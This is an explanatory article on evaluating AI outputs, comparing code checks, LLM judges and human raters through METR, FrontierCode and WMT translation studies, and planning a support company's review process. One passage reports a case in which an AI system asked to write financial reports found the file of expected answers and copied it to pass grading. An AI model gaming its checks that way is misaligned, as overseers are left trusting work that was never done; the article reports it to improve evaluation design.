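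In another task, Claude Fable 5.1 had many of Epoch's graphics to learn from but still produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one. The models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required them to infer a standard from examples or use judgment.

A model that failed to match Epoch's style in its own chart, despite having many examples to learn from, might well overlook the same fault when grading another model's chart, even though recognising good work can be easier than producing it.

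Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its task set because Claude Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time. The group now partly automates that step in its daily work.

### Where automated scores hold up

In all the comparisons so far, the automated scores were too favorable to the models. Automated scores can also be too harsh or about right, and sometimes the human verdict looks doubtful.

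Tests can reject good work, for instance when they accept only one form of answer. To see how often this happened on SWE-bench Verified, METR had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. The tests had wrongly rejected valid changes on only one of the 27. METR did not pick these changes at random, and with so few problems the true rate could be as high as 19%. Even so, the tests appear to be much better at rejecting bad changes than at identifying good ones. A team can use such tests as a first filter, so that its reviewers don't have to read work that does not function.

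A single maintainer's rejection is fairly weak evidence that a change is bad. In METR's data, maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written changes, although the projects had merged all of them. The tests passed 100%, so they matched the merge decisions better, but this comparison is unfair to the maintainers because the tests came with those changes and were bound to pass them.

LLM judges can be good at predicting which of two answers people would prefer. In the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with human voters about as often as the voters agreed with one another. The questions were general enough that a graduate student could assess the answers by reading them. Agreement is often worse in specialised fields. RAND, a policy research organisation, lists misalignment with expert judgment among the weaknesses of existing LLM judges, particularly in scientific and safety-critical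 work.

High agreement between two automated graders is much less informative. Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, writes programs that check the work of AI systems that operate a computer. When these programs and an LLM judge graded the same outputs, they agreed on 99.5% of the items that the judge had passed. This figure is useful if the company wants to replace a slower judge with faster code, but it leaves out the items that the judge failed. Two automated graders can also both be wrong about the same output.

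Scale AI also describes an AI system that was asked to write two financial risk reports. It skipped the analysis, found the file with the expected answers and copied the text word for word. The reports looked perfect and passed. Most human graders would have passed them too if they had read only the reports, because the evidence of cheating was in the transcript. Before a team pays for human reviewers, it should check whether its existing grader is given the right material.

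### Automating the maintainer's verdict

If maintainers can explain why they reject a change, benchmark designers can try to build those reasons into an automated grader. Cognition, which makes AI coding tools, does this in FrontierCode, a benchmark that grades whether a project's maintainer would merge an AI-written change. Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026.

Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, which announced the original version, describes how people set the standard. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, and defined what "mergeable" means in their own project. The grader combines unit tests, rubrics and other automated checks. It covers correctness, style, adherence to the project's conventions, the quality of the tests the model wrote, and whether the change stays within the scope of the problem.

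Part of the judgment is mechanical, even for the criteria that sound like matters of taste. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, describes two of the checks on its blog. To check scope, a program looks at the size of the change, which files it touches and whether the edits belong together. A model fails if it fixes the bug but also tidies nearby code, even correctly, because maintainers don't want to review a clean-up that nobody requested.

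In the other check, the grader runs the tests a model wrote for its fix on the original, broken code. They should fail, because the bug is still there. If they pass, they would not catch the bug if it came back. METR's staff had to read the code to decide whether a change had adequate tests. This check automates part of that judgment and takes seconds, although tests that catch the original bug could still miss others.

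METR needs a maintainer's time for every change by every new model, whereas Cognition needs it mainly when someone writes a task, and can then grade any number of models. At the support company's labor cost of $60 an hour, 40 hours per task would come to $2,400, but the cost per graded change would be very small if hundreds of models and versions attempted the task.

The weakness of this approach is that a rubric covers only the faults the maintainers foresaw, and a new model may make mistakes that no earlier one made. So the important test of FrontierCode's grader is whether it agrees with maintainers about changes they had not seen when they wrote the rubric. It could not agree perfectly, given how many previously merged changes METR's maintainers rejected. Epoch AI's review, *FrontierCode 1.1*, gives that version of the benchmark the verdict "Not enough info".

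### Which qualities need a person

The support company can use the same method to decide where to spend its reviewers' time. It should start with an overall human verdict, because it does not yet know which qualities its automated graders miss. It could take 100 drafts that passed every automated check and ask experienced support staff whether they would send each one unchanged, and if not, why not. It should mix in, say, 50 replies that colleagues wrote and sent to customers, without identifying them, to measure how often the reviewers reject normal work. At $5 a label, the 150 verdicts cost $750 and take twelve and a half hours.

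The product of this exercise is a list of reasons for rejection. The company can then sort the reasons with the following rule:

1. If a program can settle the matter from records it has access to, use a code check.
2. If not, imagine a competent person who has never worked at the company. If that person could reach the right verdict from the customer's message, the draft, the written policies and a rubric, and a second such person would usually agree, try an LLM judge. Keep it only if its verdicts match human labels.
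3. Leave everything else to people.

The second step uses an imaginary outsider because a judge model has the same limitation. It can use only what is in its prompt and what it learned in training. If an outsider would have to ask a colleague how the company usually handles such cases, the judge's verdict will be a guess. A judge also cannot settle a question on which the company's own staff still disagree.

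For the support product, the result might look like this:

| Quality of the draft | Grader | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The order number exists | Code check | A database lookup settles it |
| The return deadline is correct | Code check, with a model to extract the date | The order date and the policy determine the answer |
| The draft answers every question the customer asked | LLM judge | Everything needed is in the message and the draft |
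| The explanation is consistent with the written policy | LLM judge | The policy fits in the prompt |
| The tone suits an upset customer | People at first, then an LLM judge if it matches them | Reviewers may agree, but the judge may mistake courtesy for quality |
| This customer deserves an exception to the policy | People | The answer depends on unwritten practice |
| An experienced colleague would send the draft as it stands | People | The verdict can reveal faults that nobody has listed |

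It helps to split a verdict into parts. The lenient judge described earlier passes courteous drafts that misstate the refund deadline. Checking the deadline separately is simpler than writing a stricter prompt for the judge. Drafts express dates in many ways ("by 14 March", "until this Friday"), so a model can extract the date and a program can compare it with the correct one. The judge then grades only the remaining qualities.

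Some important qualities can't be observed in the draft. For example, a reviewer or a judge can only predict whether the customer will have to write in again. The company can check this in code later, with a simple database query that counts repeat messages.

Qualities can move up the list as the company learns to describe them. If the reviewers' comments show that they grant exceptions whenever a parcel arrived more than a week late, that practice can become a written policy that a program can check. The overall verdict is the one item that should stay with people, on a small sample, however good the other graders become, because a new version of the product may introduce faults that no earlier version had and that the existing checks don't cover.

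## Running a human evaluation that can be trusted

The support company now knows which qualities of its drafts a person needs to judge. It still has to decide who judges them, what the raters see, how they record their judgments, and what to do when they disagree. The choice of raters deserves particular care, because different raters can rank the same systems differently.

### Who should rate

| Rater | For | Against |
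|---|---|---|
| Developers | They are available at once and can fix what they find | They usually want the new version to win, and may know little about customers |
| Domain experts | They notice errors of substance | They are scarce and expensive |
| Trained raters | They apply written rules consistently and can handle large volumes | Training takes time, and they may miss whatever the rules leave out |
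| Crowd workers | Hundreds can start within days, at low prices | They often lack subject knowledge, and piece rates reward speed |
| Users | They know whether the reply solved their problem | They can't check a policy they have never read, and those who respond may be untypical |

*Demystifying evals* and similar guides advise teams to consult experts. *AI Evals*, a guide that grew out of a course for engineers and product managers, recommends giving the final say on quality to a single domain expert who understands the users, a "benevolent dictator". This is sensible for a small product, because one person can apply one standard without meeting with others to agree on it. But one person's labels can't show how much the result depends on that person. The company can let its expert set the standard and still have a colleague independently label some of the same drafts.

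### What happened when translators replaced the crowd

The best evidence on rater choice comes from machine translation, where an annual competition called WMT (now the Conference on Machine Translation) has collected human ratings since 2006. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) reports new ratings of translations from the 2020 competition. The ratings covered ten German translations of each English text and ten English translations of each Chinese text. People wrote three of the German translations and two of the English ones, and machines produced the rest.

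In the original competition, researchers and translators scored the German translations from 0 to 100, while crowd workers scored the English ones by comparing them with a reference translation. Freitag and colleagues instead asked six professional translators per language pair to mark every error, up to five per segment (a sentence or short passage), and label each by type and severity. A major error carried a penalty of five points, most minor errors carried one, and a segment too garbled to analyse carried 25.

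The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation in both language pairs. In the competition's ratings, one of the German human translations had come last out of ten, and the only human translation from Chinese that was rated had come last out of nine.

These results mix the effect of the raters with the effect of the method, but another part of the study separates them. Crowd workers and a separate group of professionals rated the same translations on the same scale from 0 to 6. For Chinese to English, the crowd ranked a machine system first and the two human translations second and seventh. The professionals ranked the human translations first and second and that system seventh. Their ranking also mostly matched the one from error marking, so the raters probably mattered more than the method. Some of the crowd's ranking could still be due to chance, since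 its average scores ranged only from 4.83 to 5.11 and each segment had one crowd rating, compared with three professional ones.

The German translation that came last in the competition was a paraphrase that linguists had made as free as they could. In the new study, crowd workers ranked it fifth, behind two machine systems, and professionals ranked it third. Freitag and colleagues think that crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easy to check. A support reviewer who doesn't know the refund policy might similarly prefer a draft that follows the customer's message point by point over one that solves the problem in an unexpected way.

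WMT has since moved towards vetted raters who mark errors. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that raters for most languages marked major and minor errors, then scored each segment from 0 to 100. Human translations no longer usually won. They reached the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs that had them, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached it in 14 of 16.

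Machines had improved a great deal since 2020, but the choice of raters may also have affected the result. In six of the 15 pairs, the raters were professional translators or a mix of translators and linguists, and the human translation reached the top group in five of those pairs. In the other nine, the raters were mostly high-performing crowd workers or a university's pool of linguists, researchers and students, and the human translation reached the top group in one. This pattern fits the 2021 result, but the languages could also explain it, since machines may be weaker in Icelandic or Estonian than in Russian.

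The 2025 competition also used automatic scores to decide which systems people would rate. One system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first on those scores in every language pair except one but did considerably worse with human raters, possibly because its developers had used similar automatic scores to train it. For the next competition, WMT (2026) announced that people would rate every system except obviously broken ones, and that it would publish no preliminary ranking from automatic scores. It also switched to showing raters several translations side by side.

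### What raters see and how they answer

Raters need enough context to find the errors that matter. In 2018 a research team claimed that its system translated news as well as human translators did, because raters saw no significant difference between the two sets of translations. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) argues that raters who judge sentences in isolation can't detect errors that appear only when sentences are read together. A support reviewer who sees only the draft has the same problem, so the company should also show the customer's message, any earlier conversation, the order record and the relevant policy.

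The evaluation should hide from reviewers which version wrote each draft and any verdict from an LLM judge. Freitag and colleagues removed the systems' names and gave each rater the documents and systems in a different random order. This matters because raters get tired and their standards shift. If a reviewer read all the old version's drafts on Monday and all the new version's on Friday, a shift in the reviewer's standards would look like a difference between the versions.

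*AI Evals* recommends that reviewers give a pass or fail verdict rather than a rating from 1 to 5. The verdict corresponds to a real decision, whether to send the draft, and gives a score anyone can interpret. But it treats a clumsy greeting and a wrong refund amount as the same failure, so the reviewer should add a short reason.

A scale records how bad the failure is, but people use scales differently. In the Chinese–English part of Freitag and colleagues' study, the strictest translator gave 79% more error points than the most lenient, though each rated a similar amount of text from every system. This distorted the ranking little, because each translator rated all ten versions of any document they worked on, so a strict translator was strict with every system. If each translator had rated different systems, the ranking would have partly reflected how strict the translators were.

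Side-by-side comparison makes small differences easier to see. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators score translations from English into Japanese, showing one to four at a time. With three on the screen, a segment took 53.7 seconds on average instead of 77.8, and the average gap between two raters' scores fell from 20 to 17 points out of 100. A fourth translation brought no further improvement. Position on the screen made little difference, and a stronger translation alongside lowered a translation's score only slightly.

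The translators marked fewer errors per segment with three translations on the screen at once than with one (1.5 against 1.9), so some of the time saved may have come from less thorough reading. All ten translations also received higher average scores in the side-by-side format. The format is therefore a good choice for ranking versions, but the company shouldn't compare a pass rate from side-by-side reviews with one from single reviews.

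### Written criteria and a pilot

Anthropic considers a task good if two domain experts would independently reach the same pass/fail verdict on it. This standard requires written criteria, but *AI Evals* warns against writing detailed ones too early, because reviewers with a checklist overlook problems that aren't on it. In the guide's example, a support system correctly passes refund requests to a human agent, but the team has to read several conversations before realising that customers find the process frustrating.

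The company can follow both pieces of advice by working in stages. An expert reads about 30 drafts, writes free-form notes, groups the problems, and turns them into a short rubric. Two reviewers then try the rubric on fresh drafts and discuss every disagreement. The score should include only labels given after the rubric is final, because the reviewers gave the earlier ones under different rules.

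Definitions should refer to consequences where possible. WMT (2026) defines a major translation error as one that confuses the meaning or misrepresents the source, and a minor one as an imperfection that leaves the core message intact. The support company could fail any draft that would lead the customer to do the wrong thing, and pass one that is only stiff in tone.

Clearer instructions help to a degree. Before their side-by-side experiment, Zouhar and colleagues compared the previous WMT procedure with one that had better guidelines, a tutorial and a description for each part of the scale. With the new procedure, the average gap between two raters' scores fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points. Raters also marked more errors (3.5 per segment, up from 2.8) and took about 11% longer. In the larger experiment, which used the same improved instructions but different translators and a different selection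 of translations, the gap was 20 points. So the raters and the material affected agreement at least as much as the instructions did.

An error checklist can also miss what is good about an output. After the 2025 competition, a translation researcher re-examined some of the Serbian translations and marked exceptionally natural passages as well as errors. A mid-ranked system had the most such passages, at 5.7% of its words compared with 4.2% for the human translation, but it also made many grammatical mistakes. If the company cares about unusually helpful replies, its rubric needs a way to record them.

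### How many raters per draft

One rater per draft is usually enough to estimate a pass rate, because extra drafts help more than extra raters, as with GDPval's tasks. Suppose the company can afford 300 labels, half the drafts are good, and two reviewers agree 88% of the time. One label on each of 300 drafts gives a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for two labels on each of 150 drafts. Similarly, when Freitag and colleagues simulated studies with 900 ratings, they got more accurate rankings by rating three consecutive sentences from each of many documents than by rating longer stretches of fewer documents.

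The number of ratings needed also depends on the material. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking needed about 950 ratings per system for English-to-German translation, but about 3,700 for Chinese-to-English, where the translations had more errors and the raters differed more.

A second label is still worth buying for some drafts, because it is the only way to find out how much the reviewers disagree. It also makes the labels on those drafts more accurate, which matters if the company later uses them to test a judge.

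### Disagreements that can be fixed and those that can't

Reviewers should record their verdicts before they talk to each other, because otherwise the more senior or more stubborn person tends to win. If they disagree, each can then explain their verdict to the other, which usually reveals the cause of the disagreement. Sometimes a reviewer overlooked a sentence and will correct the label.

Raters sometimes disagreed because the rubric didn't cover a case. Serbian uses both the Cyrillic and Latin alphabets, and the 2025 competition asked for Cyrillic. When a system produced correct Serbian in the Latin alphabet, raters marked every word as an error but gave the segments scores from 10 to 90. One more line in the instructions would probably have prevented most of that spread.

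In other cases both reviewers understand the rule and the draft, and still disagree. For example, one might think that an apology should come before the solution, and the other that it wastes an angry customer's time. A stricter rubric can force them to give the same verdict, but then the label only records the opinion of whoever wrote the rubric. It is better to report the split, such as "reviewers passed 70% of drafts, failed 20% and disagreed on 10%". Results should also be reported separately for reviewers with different expertise. If billing specialists fail drafts that general support staff pass, averaging the two groups hides the problems the specialists found.

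The company still needs one label per draft for many purposes. A majority vote among three reviewers is simple and treats them as equals, which suits questions of taste. A senior expert's decision suits questions of fact or policy, where two reviewers can easily make the same mistake. Discussion until everyone agrees can bring out facts that one reviewer missed, but it is slow and makes the final labels look more certain than they are. The company should keep the original verdicts whichever method it uses.

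### The human ceiling

The human ceiling is the rate at which qualified people agree with each other, and it helps show how good a judge's agreement with people is. A judge that agrees with two support specialists on 86% of drafts is about as consistent as another colleague if the specialists agree with each other on 88%, but it would look poor if they agreed on 98%.

*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports results from the 2025 WMT competition for automatic graders. The task was to find the exact location of translation errors, and the score (from 0 to 100%) combined the share of marked text that was really wrong with the share of wrong text that the grader had marked. Human annotators scored only 47%, so a model's score should be compared with 47% rather than 100%. Even by that standard, the best language models were far behind, at 9% to 13%.

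A judge can score above the ceiling. Suppose the two specialists are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently. If they agree on 88% of drafts, each is right about 93.6% of the time, since 0.936² + 0.064² ≈ 0.88. A perfect judge would then agree with either of them on about 93.6% of drafts, which is more often than they agree with each other. So it isn't paradoxical that GPT-4 agreed with voters more often than voters agreed with each other in the 2023 study of chatbots.

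A judge and a specialist have to be compared against the same reference. Under the same assumptions, the majority verdict of three specialists is right 98.8% of the time, and a fourth specialist would agree with it on about 93% of drafts. A judge that agreed with the majority on 90% of drafts would therefore be doing worse than the fourth specialist, even though 90% is above the 88% ceiling.

Agreement also depends on how much the outputs differ. In the 2025 translation results, the correlation between raters' scores ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic. In Maasai, every system averaged below 10 points out of 100, so the translations differed little in quality. High agreement doesn't prove that the ratings are accurate, because reviewers who have learned the same wrong policy will agree with each other.

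### Why human labels are not a gold standard

People tend to trust confident text. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, secretly instructed language models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, and asked crowd workers to mark the errors. The researchers then carefully marked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowd missed many factual errors, and missed more of them when the answer was assertive. They thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. (The researchers knew what they were testing, so their labels aren't a perfect reference either.)

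Inattention doesn't explain this well. In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues included answers to a different question, and the crowd correctly rated these below the genuine answer beside them over 97% of the time. But the crowd also rated them as less factual, even though an off-topic answer can be true. A bad overall impression seems to have affected the ratings on individual criteria.

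Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained and well-motivated raters, or several raters per item, but they tested neither remedy. Freitag and colleagues provide some support, since they found that professionals who had to point to specific errors separated human from machine translations more clearly than professionals who gave only a score. The simplest protection for the support company is to have reviewers check each date and amount against the records before they give an overall verdict.

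Raters also pay attention to the form of a text. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 crowd workers whether short texts came from a person or a machine. The workers were right 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 but only 49.9% with GPT-3, which is no better than guessing. This could just mean that GPT-3 wrote well. The workers' explanations are more worrying. They mentioned form, such as spelling and style, nearly twice as often as content, and used the same features to argue for opposite answers.

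Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of short training. Only practice examples with explained answers improved accuracy significantly, and only to 55%. The examples also drew people's attention to content, doubling the share of comments about it to 50%. Spotting machine text is a different task from grading quality, but the result suggests that a few minutes of training will not make a crowd worker an expert.

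Experienced raters make mistakes too, particularly on long or difficult material. The researcher who re-examined the Serbian translations found obviously incorrect or non-existent words that the official raters had left unmarked, and correct passages that they had marked as errors. To limit fatigue, Kocmi and colleagues divided most of the work into tasks of about an hour. For the two language pairs with the most detailed error marking, they cut documents to at most 12 sentences. These precautions are reasonable, although nobody compared them with longer sessions. Kocmi and colleagues also had every rater for a language complete one identical task, which makes it possible to spot unusually strict or careless raters. The company could likewise have all its raters evaluate the same dozen drafts.

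Some raters now hand the work to an AI model. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of crowd workers on a summarising task used one. In a follow-up study, the researchers asked workers not to use AI and made copying text harder, which roughly halved AI use from about 30%. Those tasks involved writing, so the figures may not apply to pass/fail verdicts. Attention checks also offer less protection than they used to. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks in online surveys.

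Deliberate AI assistance can improve labels. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* cites a 2025 study in which people corrected machine-marked errors instead of starting from scratch. They caught errors people had otherwise missed and took up to 12% less time. But if the company wants to test an LLM judge, its reviewers have to work without AI, because reviewers who have seen a model's assessment are more likely to agree with it.

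Finally, many human evaluations are hard to repeat. In the ReproHum project, Anya Belz and colleagues looked for published evaluations of language systems that other laboratories could repeat. They reported in 2023 that only 13% of the papers they considered were practical to reproduce and had enough information available. All but one of the experiments they selected had flaws that made repeating them questionable.

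More recent work suggests that careful studies are only partly repeatable. When professional translators scored the same translation twice in Zouhar and colleagues' experiments, their two scores differed by 5.5 to 14 points on average, depending on the set-up. When the Serbian researcher graded 40 documents again, Gemini, GPT-4.1, Shy-hunyuan-MT and the human translation stayed near the top and the weakest system stayed last, but two systems with high official scores did notably worse. A repeat study will probably confirm large differences but may not confirm small ones. Clark and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions and training that raters received. A company should also keep these, along with every individual verdict, so that it can run the same study next year.

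### A plan for the support company

The company wants to know what share of its drafts are good enough to send. It picks two experienced support agents who didn't help build the product, and a senior colleague who owns the rubric and settles disagreements. It draws 230 drafts at random from a month of ordinary traffic, without excluding dull or difficult ones.

Both reviewers grade 30 of the drafts as a pilot, then all three people spend an hour on the disagreements and revise the rubric. If the revision is substantial, they repeat the pilot with new drafts. The main study uses the other 200 drafts. Both reviewers grade 100 of these, chosen at random, and split the rest evenly. They work separately, in different random orders, for at most an hour at a time, without seeing the product version or any automated verdict. They mark each draft as a pass or a fail and give a one-line reason.

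| Step | Labels | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot: 30 drafts, two reviewers | 60 | 5 | $300 |
| Pilot discussion: three people, one hour | – | 3 | $180 |
| One label on each of 200 drafts | 200 | 16⅔ | $1,000 |
| Second label on 100 of them | 100 | 8⅓ | $500 |
| Senior colleague settles about 12 disagreements | 12 | 1 | $60 |
| Total | 372 | 34 | $2,040 |

The last step assumes that the reviewers agree on 88% of the shared drafts. The discussion costs $60 an hour, the same as labelling. Each reviewer grades 180 drafts, which takes 15 hours, or about eight working days at two sessions a day.

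With a pass rate near 50%, a sample of 200 drafts gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. This sample is large enough to distinguish a product that works half the time from one that works two-thirds of the time, but far too small to detect a five-point improvement between versions. The estimate of the human ceiling, based on the 100 shared drafts, has a margin of error of about 6 points.

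For each disagreement, the senior colleague also notes whether it came from an oversight, an unclear rule or a real difference of opinion. If one unclear rule caused several disagreements, the company should clarify it and have the reviewers recheck every draft it affects, including those they agreed on, since two people can misread a vague rule in the same way.

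## Building automated checks and a judge from human labels

After the human study, the support company has 200 drafts, each with a verdict and a one-line reason. The reasons are more useful for automation than the verdicts, because a team can only write a check for a fault it can describe.

### Reading before automating

*AI Evals* recommends starting with error analysis, which means reading outputs, noting what is wrong with each, sorting the notes into groups and counting them. A domain expert should annotate at least 30 outputs before asking an AI model for suggestions, because early suggestions could steer the expert away from problems that only someone who knows the product would notice. A model can then search for similar cases, and the expert accepts or rejects each one. The guide suggests reviewing about 100 varied outputs, and continuing as long as new ones reveal new kinds of failure.

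The notes should cover anything that makes a reply less useful, even if the language model didn't cause it. They should generally record the first fault in each reply, because one fault often causes others. For example, a reply based on the wrong order will probably get the deadline and the refund wrong too.

Suppose that 100 of the company's 200 drafts failed, and that the first faults sort as follows:

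| First fault | Drafts | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong return deadline | 30 | Code check, with a model to extract the date |
| A question left unanswered | 24 | LLM judge |
| Contradicts the written policy | 16 | LLM judge |
| No tracking link, because the product has no tracking data | 12 | Fix the product |
| Wrong tone for the customer | 10 | People for now |
| Order number doesn't exist | 5 | Code check |
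| Other | 3 | People |

Some of these faults may not need a grader. *AI Evals* points out that many outputs fail to meet preferences that nobody gave the model. If the product's instructions don't tell the model to answer every question, adding one sentence might remove most of the 24 failures. A judge needs more than 100 labelled examples and regular maintenance, so it is best kept for failures that persist after such fixes.

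Code checks take less work to validate. For every condition, the programmer needs at least one example that should pass and one that should fail, plus the awkward cases found during the reading, such as an order on the last day of its return period. The model that extracts dates needs its own test, since a correct comparison with a misread date still gives the wrong verdict.

*An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product* recommends writing evaluations before building a feature, as many programmers do with tests. *AI Evals* generally advises against this because teams can't predict how a language model will fail, but it makes an exception for firm rules, such as never mentioning a competitor. The company can follow both pieces of advice. It could have written the deadline check before it had any drafts, but it probably wouldn't have guessed that unanswered questions would be the second most common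 fault.

### Criteria drift

People's standards can change while they grade. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine industry practitioners using a tool called EvalGen. It suggests criteria, writes several candidate checks for each one (in code or as judge prompts), has the user grade some outputs, and keeps the checks that best match the grades. The practitioners graded lists of names and other entities that a model had extracted from tweets.

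The nine participants in a study by Shankar and colleagues needed criteria to grade outputs but worked out those criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes criteria drift. Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and also reinterpreted existing ones. Two of the five began by failing any list that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more lists, they wanted to pass those with mostly proper nouns. One of these two also admitted to failing outputs just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

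A study of nine people on one small task can't show how common or how large such drift is. But guarding against it takes little effort, and the mechanism is plausible because few people know what they think of an odd case before they see it.

Drift can make a standard better or worse. A reviewer who decides that "the payments team will confirm the date by Friday" counts as answering a question now understands the job better. But the two practitioners who moved from "all" to "most" may have got used to the model's mistakes, and a reviewer who relaxes like this will favor whichever version they grade later. One way to tell the difference is to ask the reviewer for a reason that refers to the customer rather than to what the model usually does.

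Drift is another reason not to write a detailed rubric before seeing outputs. The company should write down in advance only what it already knows, such as its refund policy. If the rubric changes later and reviewers don't recheck the old labels, the judge's examples will be labeled under two standards and contradict each other.

The rubric also needs examples, because people can agree on its words and mean different things. Two EvalGen users wanted no hashtags in the output. One wanted "#Nike" changed to "Nike", and the other wanted the name left out altogether. EvalGen wrote the same code for both, a search for the hashtag character, which matched only one user's grades.

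### Designing the judge

Judges usually work best with one criterion each. When a judge grades everything at once, one striking quality can affect the whole verdict, and the team can't tell from the score what to fix. Five separate judges would cost the company five cents per draft, still a hundredth of the price of a human label.

Listing several criteria in one prompt seems to help much less. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges on 400 pairs of chatbot answers that already had human preference labels. Adding a five-part rubric to the prompt changed agreement with people by −1 to +2.2 percentage points. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement from 58% to 65%, but hardly affected Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and many newer ones reason before answering without being asked.

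*AI Evals* recommends pass/fail verdicts over scales for both LLM judges and people. To track gradual progress, it suggests counting small pass/fail checks, such as how many of five expected facts an answer contains. Scores on a fine scale look more precise than they are. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the same 2,000 answers from 0 to 10, and their scores differed by 0.54 points on average. If the pass mark falls between two such close scores, one judge passes the answer and the other fails it.

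For the policy criterion, the prompt should also include the policy text and the order record. It can include a reference answer, but the judge may then fail good drafts that take a different approach. A list of points that any good reply must contain is safer.

Here is a prompt for the criterion about unanswered questions:

```
Check one thing about a draft reply to a customer:
does it answer every question the customer asked?

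Ignore tone, length, layout and factual accuracy.
Other checks cover those.

1. List every question in the customer's message.
2. For each, quote the words in the draft that answer it,
   or write "none".
3. Give one verdict.
   PASS: every question has an answer, or the draft states
   who will answer it and by when.
   FAIL: at least one question has neither.
   UNKNOWN: the message depends on something missing here,
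   such as an attachment.

In an example of FAIL, the customer asks for a refund date and whether to return the gift box, and the draft gives the date but never mentions the box. In an example of PASS, the customer asks for a refund date, and the draft promises that the payments team will confirm it by Friday.

Inputs: {customer's message} {earlier conversation} {draft}
```

The examples should come from human-labelled drafts, preferably borderline ones, since the judge will handle obvious cases without them. The rule about naming who will answer is the kind of detail reviewers tend to discover only while grading. The quotations make the judge's mistakes easy to find because they let a reviewer see which question it missed.

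The judge can answer "unknown" instead of guessing when the prompt lacks information needed to grade a draft, and the company can send those drafts to a person. But a judge can overuse this option, so the company should count the unknowns and check whether its reviewers also find those drafts impossible to grade.

*AI Evals* suggests developing the prompt with a powerful model, then trying cheaper ones and measuring how much accuracy is lost. Sometimes the cheaper model is more accurate. In Soumik's tests, the best result came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-tier model, using a rubric, step-by-step reasoning and a second run with the answers in reverse order. It agreed with people 71% of the time at about a tenth of a cent per comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 69.5% with the same method at about 15 times the price.

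### Labels for tuning and labels for testing

*AI Evals* recommends 100 to 200 labelled examples for each kind of failure that needs a judge, split into three sets. The training set (10% to 20% of the examples) supplies the examples in the prompt. The development set (40% to 45%) is for trying out prompts and studying disagreements. The test set (also 40% to 45%) stays untouched until the judge is finished.

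The test set has to stay separate because every change to the prompt uses information from the development set. After 20 revisions, the team has kept a prompt partly because it happened to suit the drafts in that set, even if the prompt includes none of them. If the team then revises the judge because of a poor test result, the test set has become development data and the team needs a new one.

For the criterion about unanswered questions, the company could use 160 examples, with 24 for training, 68 for development and 68 for the test. *AI Evals* recommends 30 to 50 passes and an equal number of failures in both the development and test sets, so 80 of the 160 drafts should be failures. The passes can come from the 100 drafts that passed overall. Drafts that failed for some other reason would need another review before they could be used as passes, because the reviewers noted only the first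 fault and may not have checked for unanswered questions.

Failures are harder to find, and the company has 24 and needs 56 more. If 12% of drafts have this fault, it would have to label about 470 more random drafts, for roughly $2,300. If it uses a model to search for likely cases and half of the suggestions are right, it would need only 112 labels, for $560. However, the search will mostly find failures that resemble the known ones, which are also the easiest for the judge to catch, so the test set should include some failures from a random sample. Because half of the drafts in the test set are failures, overall accuracy on it won't equal accuracy on ordinary traffic.

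### What sways a judge

A judge can be wrong because it can't assess the material or because something irrelevant affects its verdict. To separate these causes, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, started with comparisons that a judge got right. They then added an irrelevant feature, for example by making the worse answer longer or more assertive, and counted how many verdicts became wrong. Across 12 such features, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 35% of its correct verdicts and Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 10%.

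Part of that 10% is noise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only about two points, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell by more than 21. Bias doesn't show up in ordinary accuracy figures. Two of the specialised judges that Zhou and colleagues tested were each right on about 83% of the original pairs, but one changed 11% of its correct verdicts and the other 23%.

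#### Position

A judge that compares two answers may favor one because of its position. Soumik showed five judges pairs of identical answers and, for each judge, subtracted the share of verdicts for one position from the share for the other. The difference was at most 0.04 for every judge, and he concludes that position bias is now negligible.

Testing a judge on two identical answers can miss position bias, because the judge can call a tie even if it would favor one position when two different answers are close in quality. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), 15 judges saw pairs of different answers in both orders and picked a winner each time. The estimates imply that Claude Sonnet 4.6 would choose the first of two equally good answers about 80% of the time, and DeepSeek-chat about 8%. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*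 that three recent models gave the same verdict in both orders on only 80% to 87% of pairs.

The support company's pass/fail judge avoids this problem because it grades one draft at a time. Length, style and self-preference could still affect it, although most of the evidence on those biases also comes from comparisons.

#### Length

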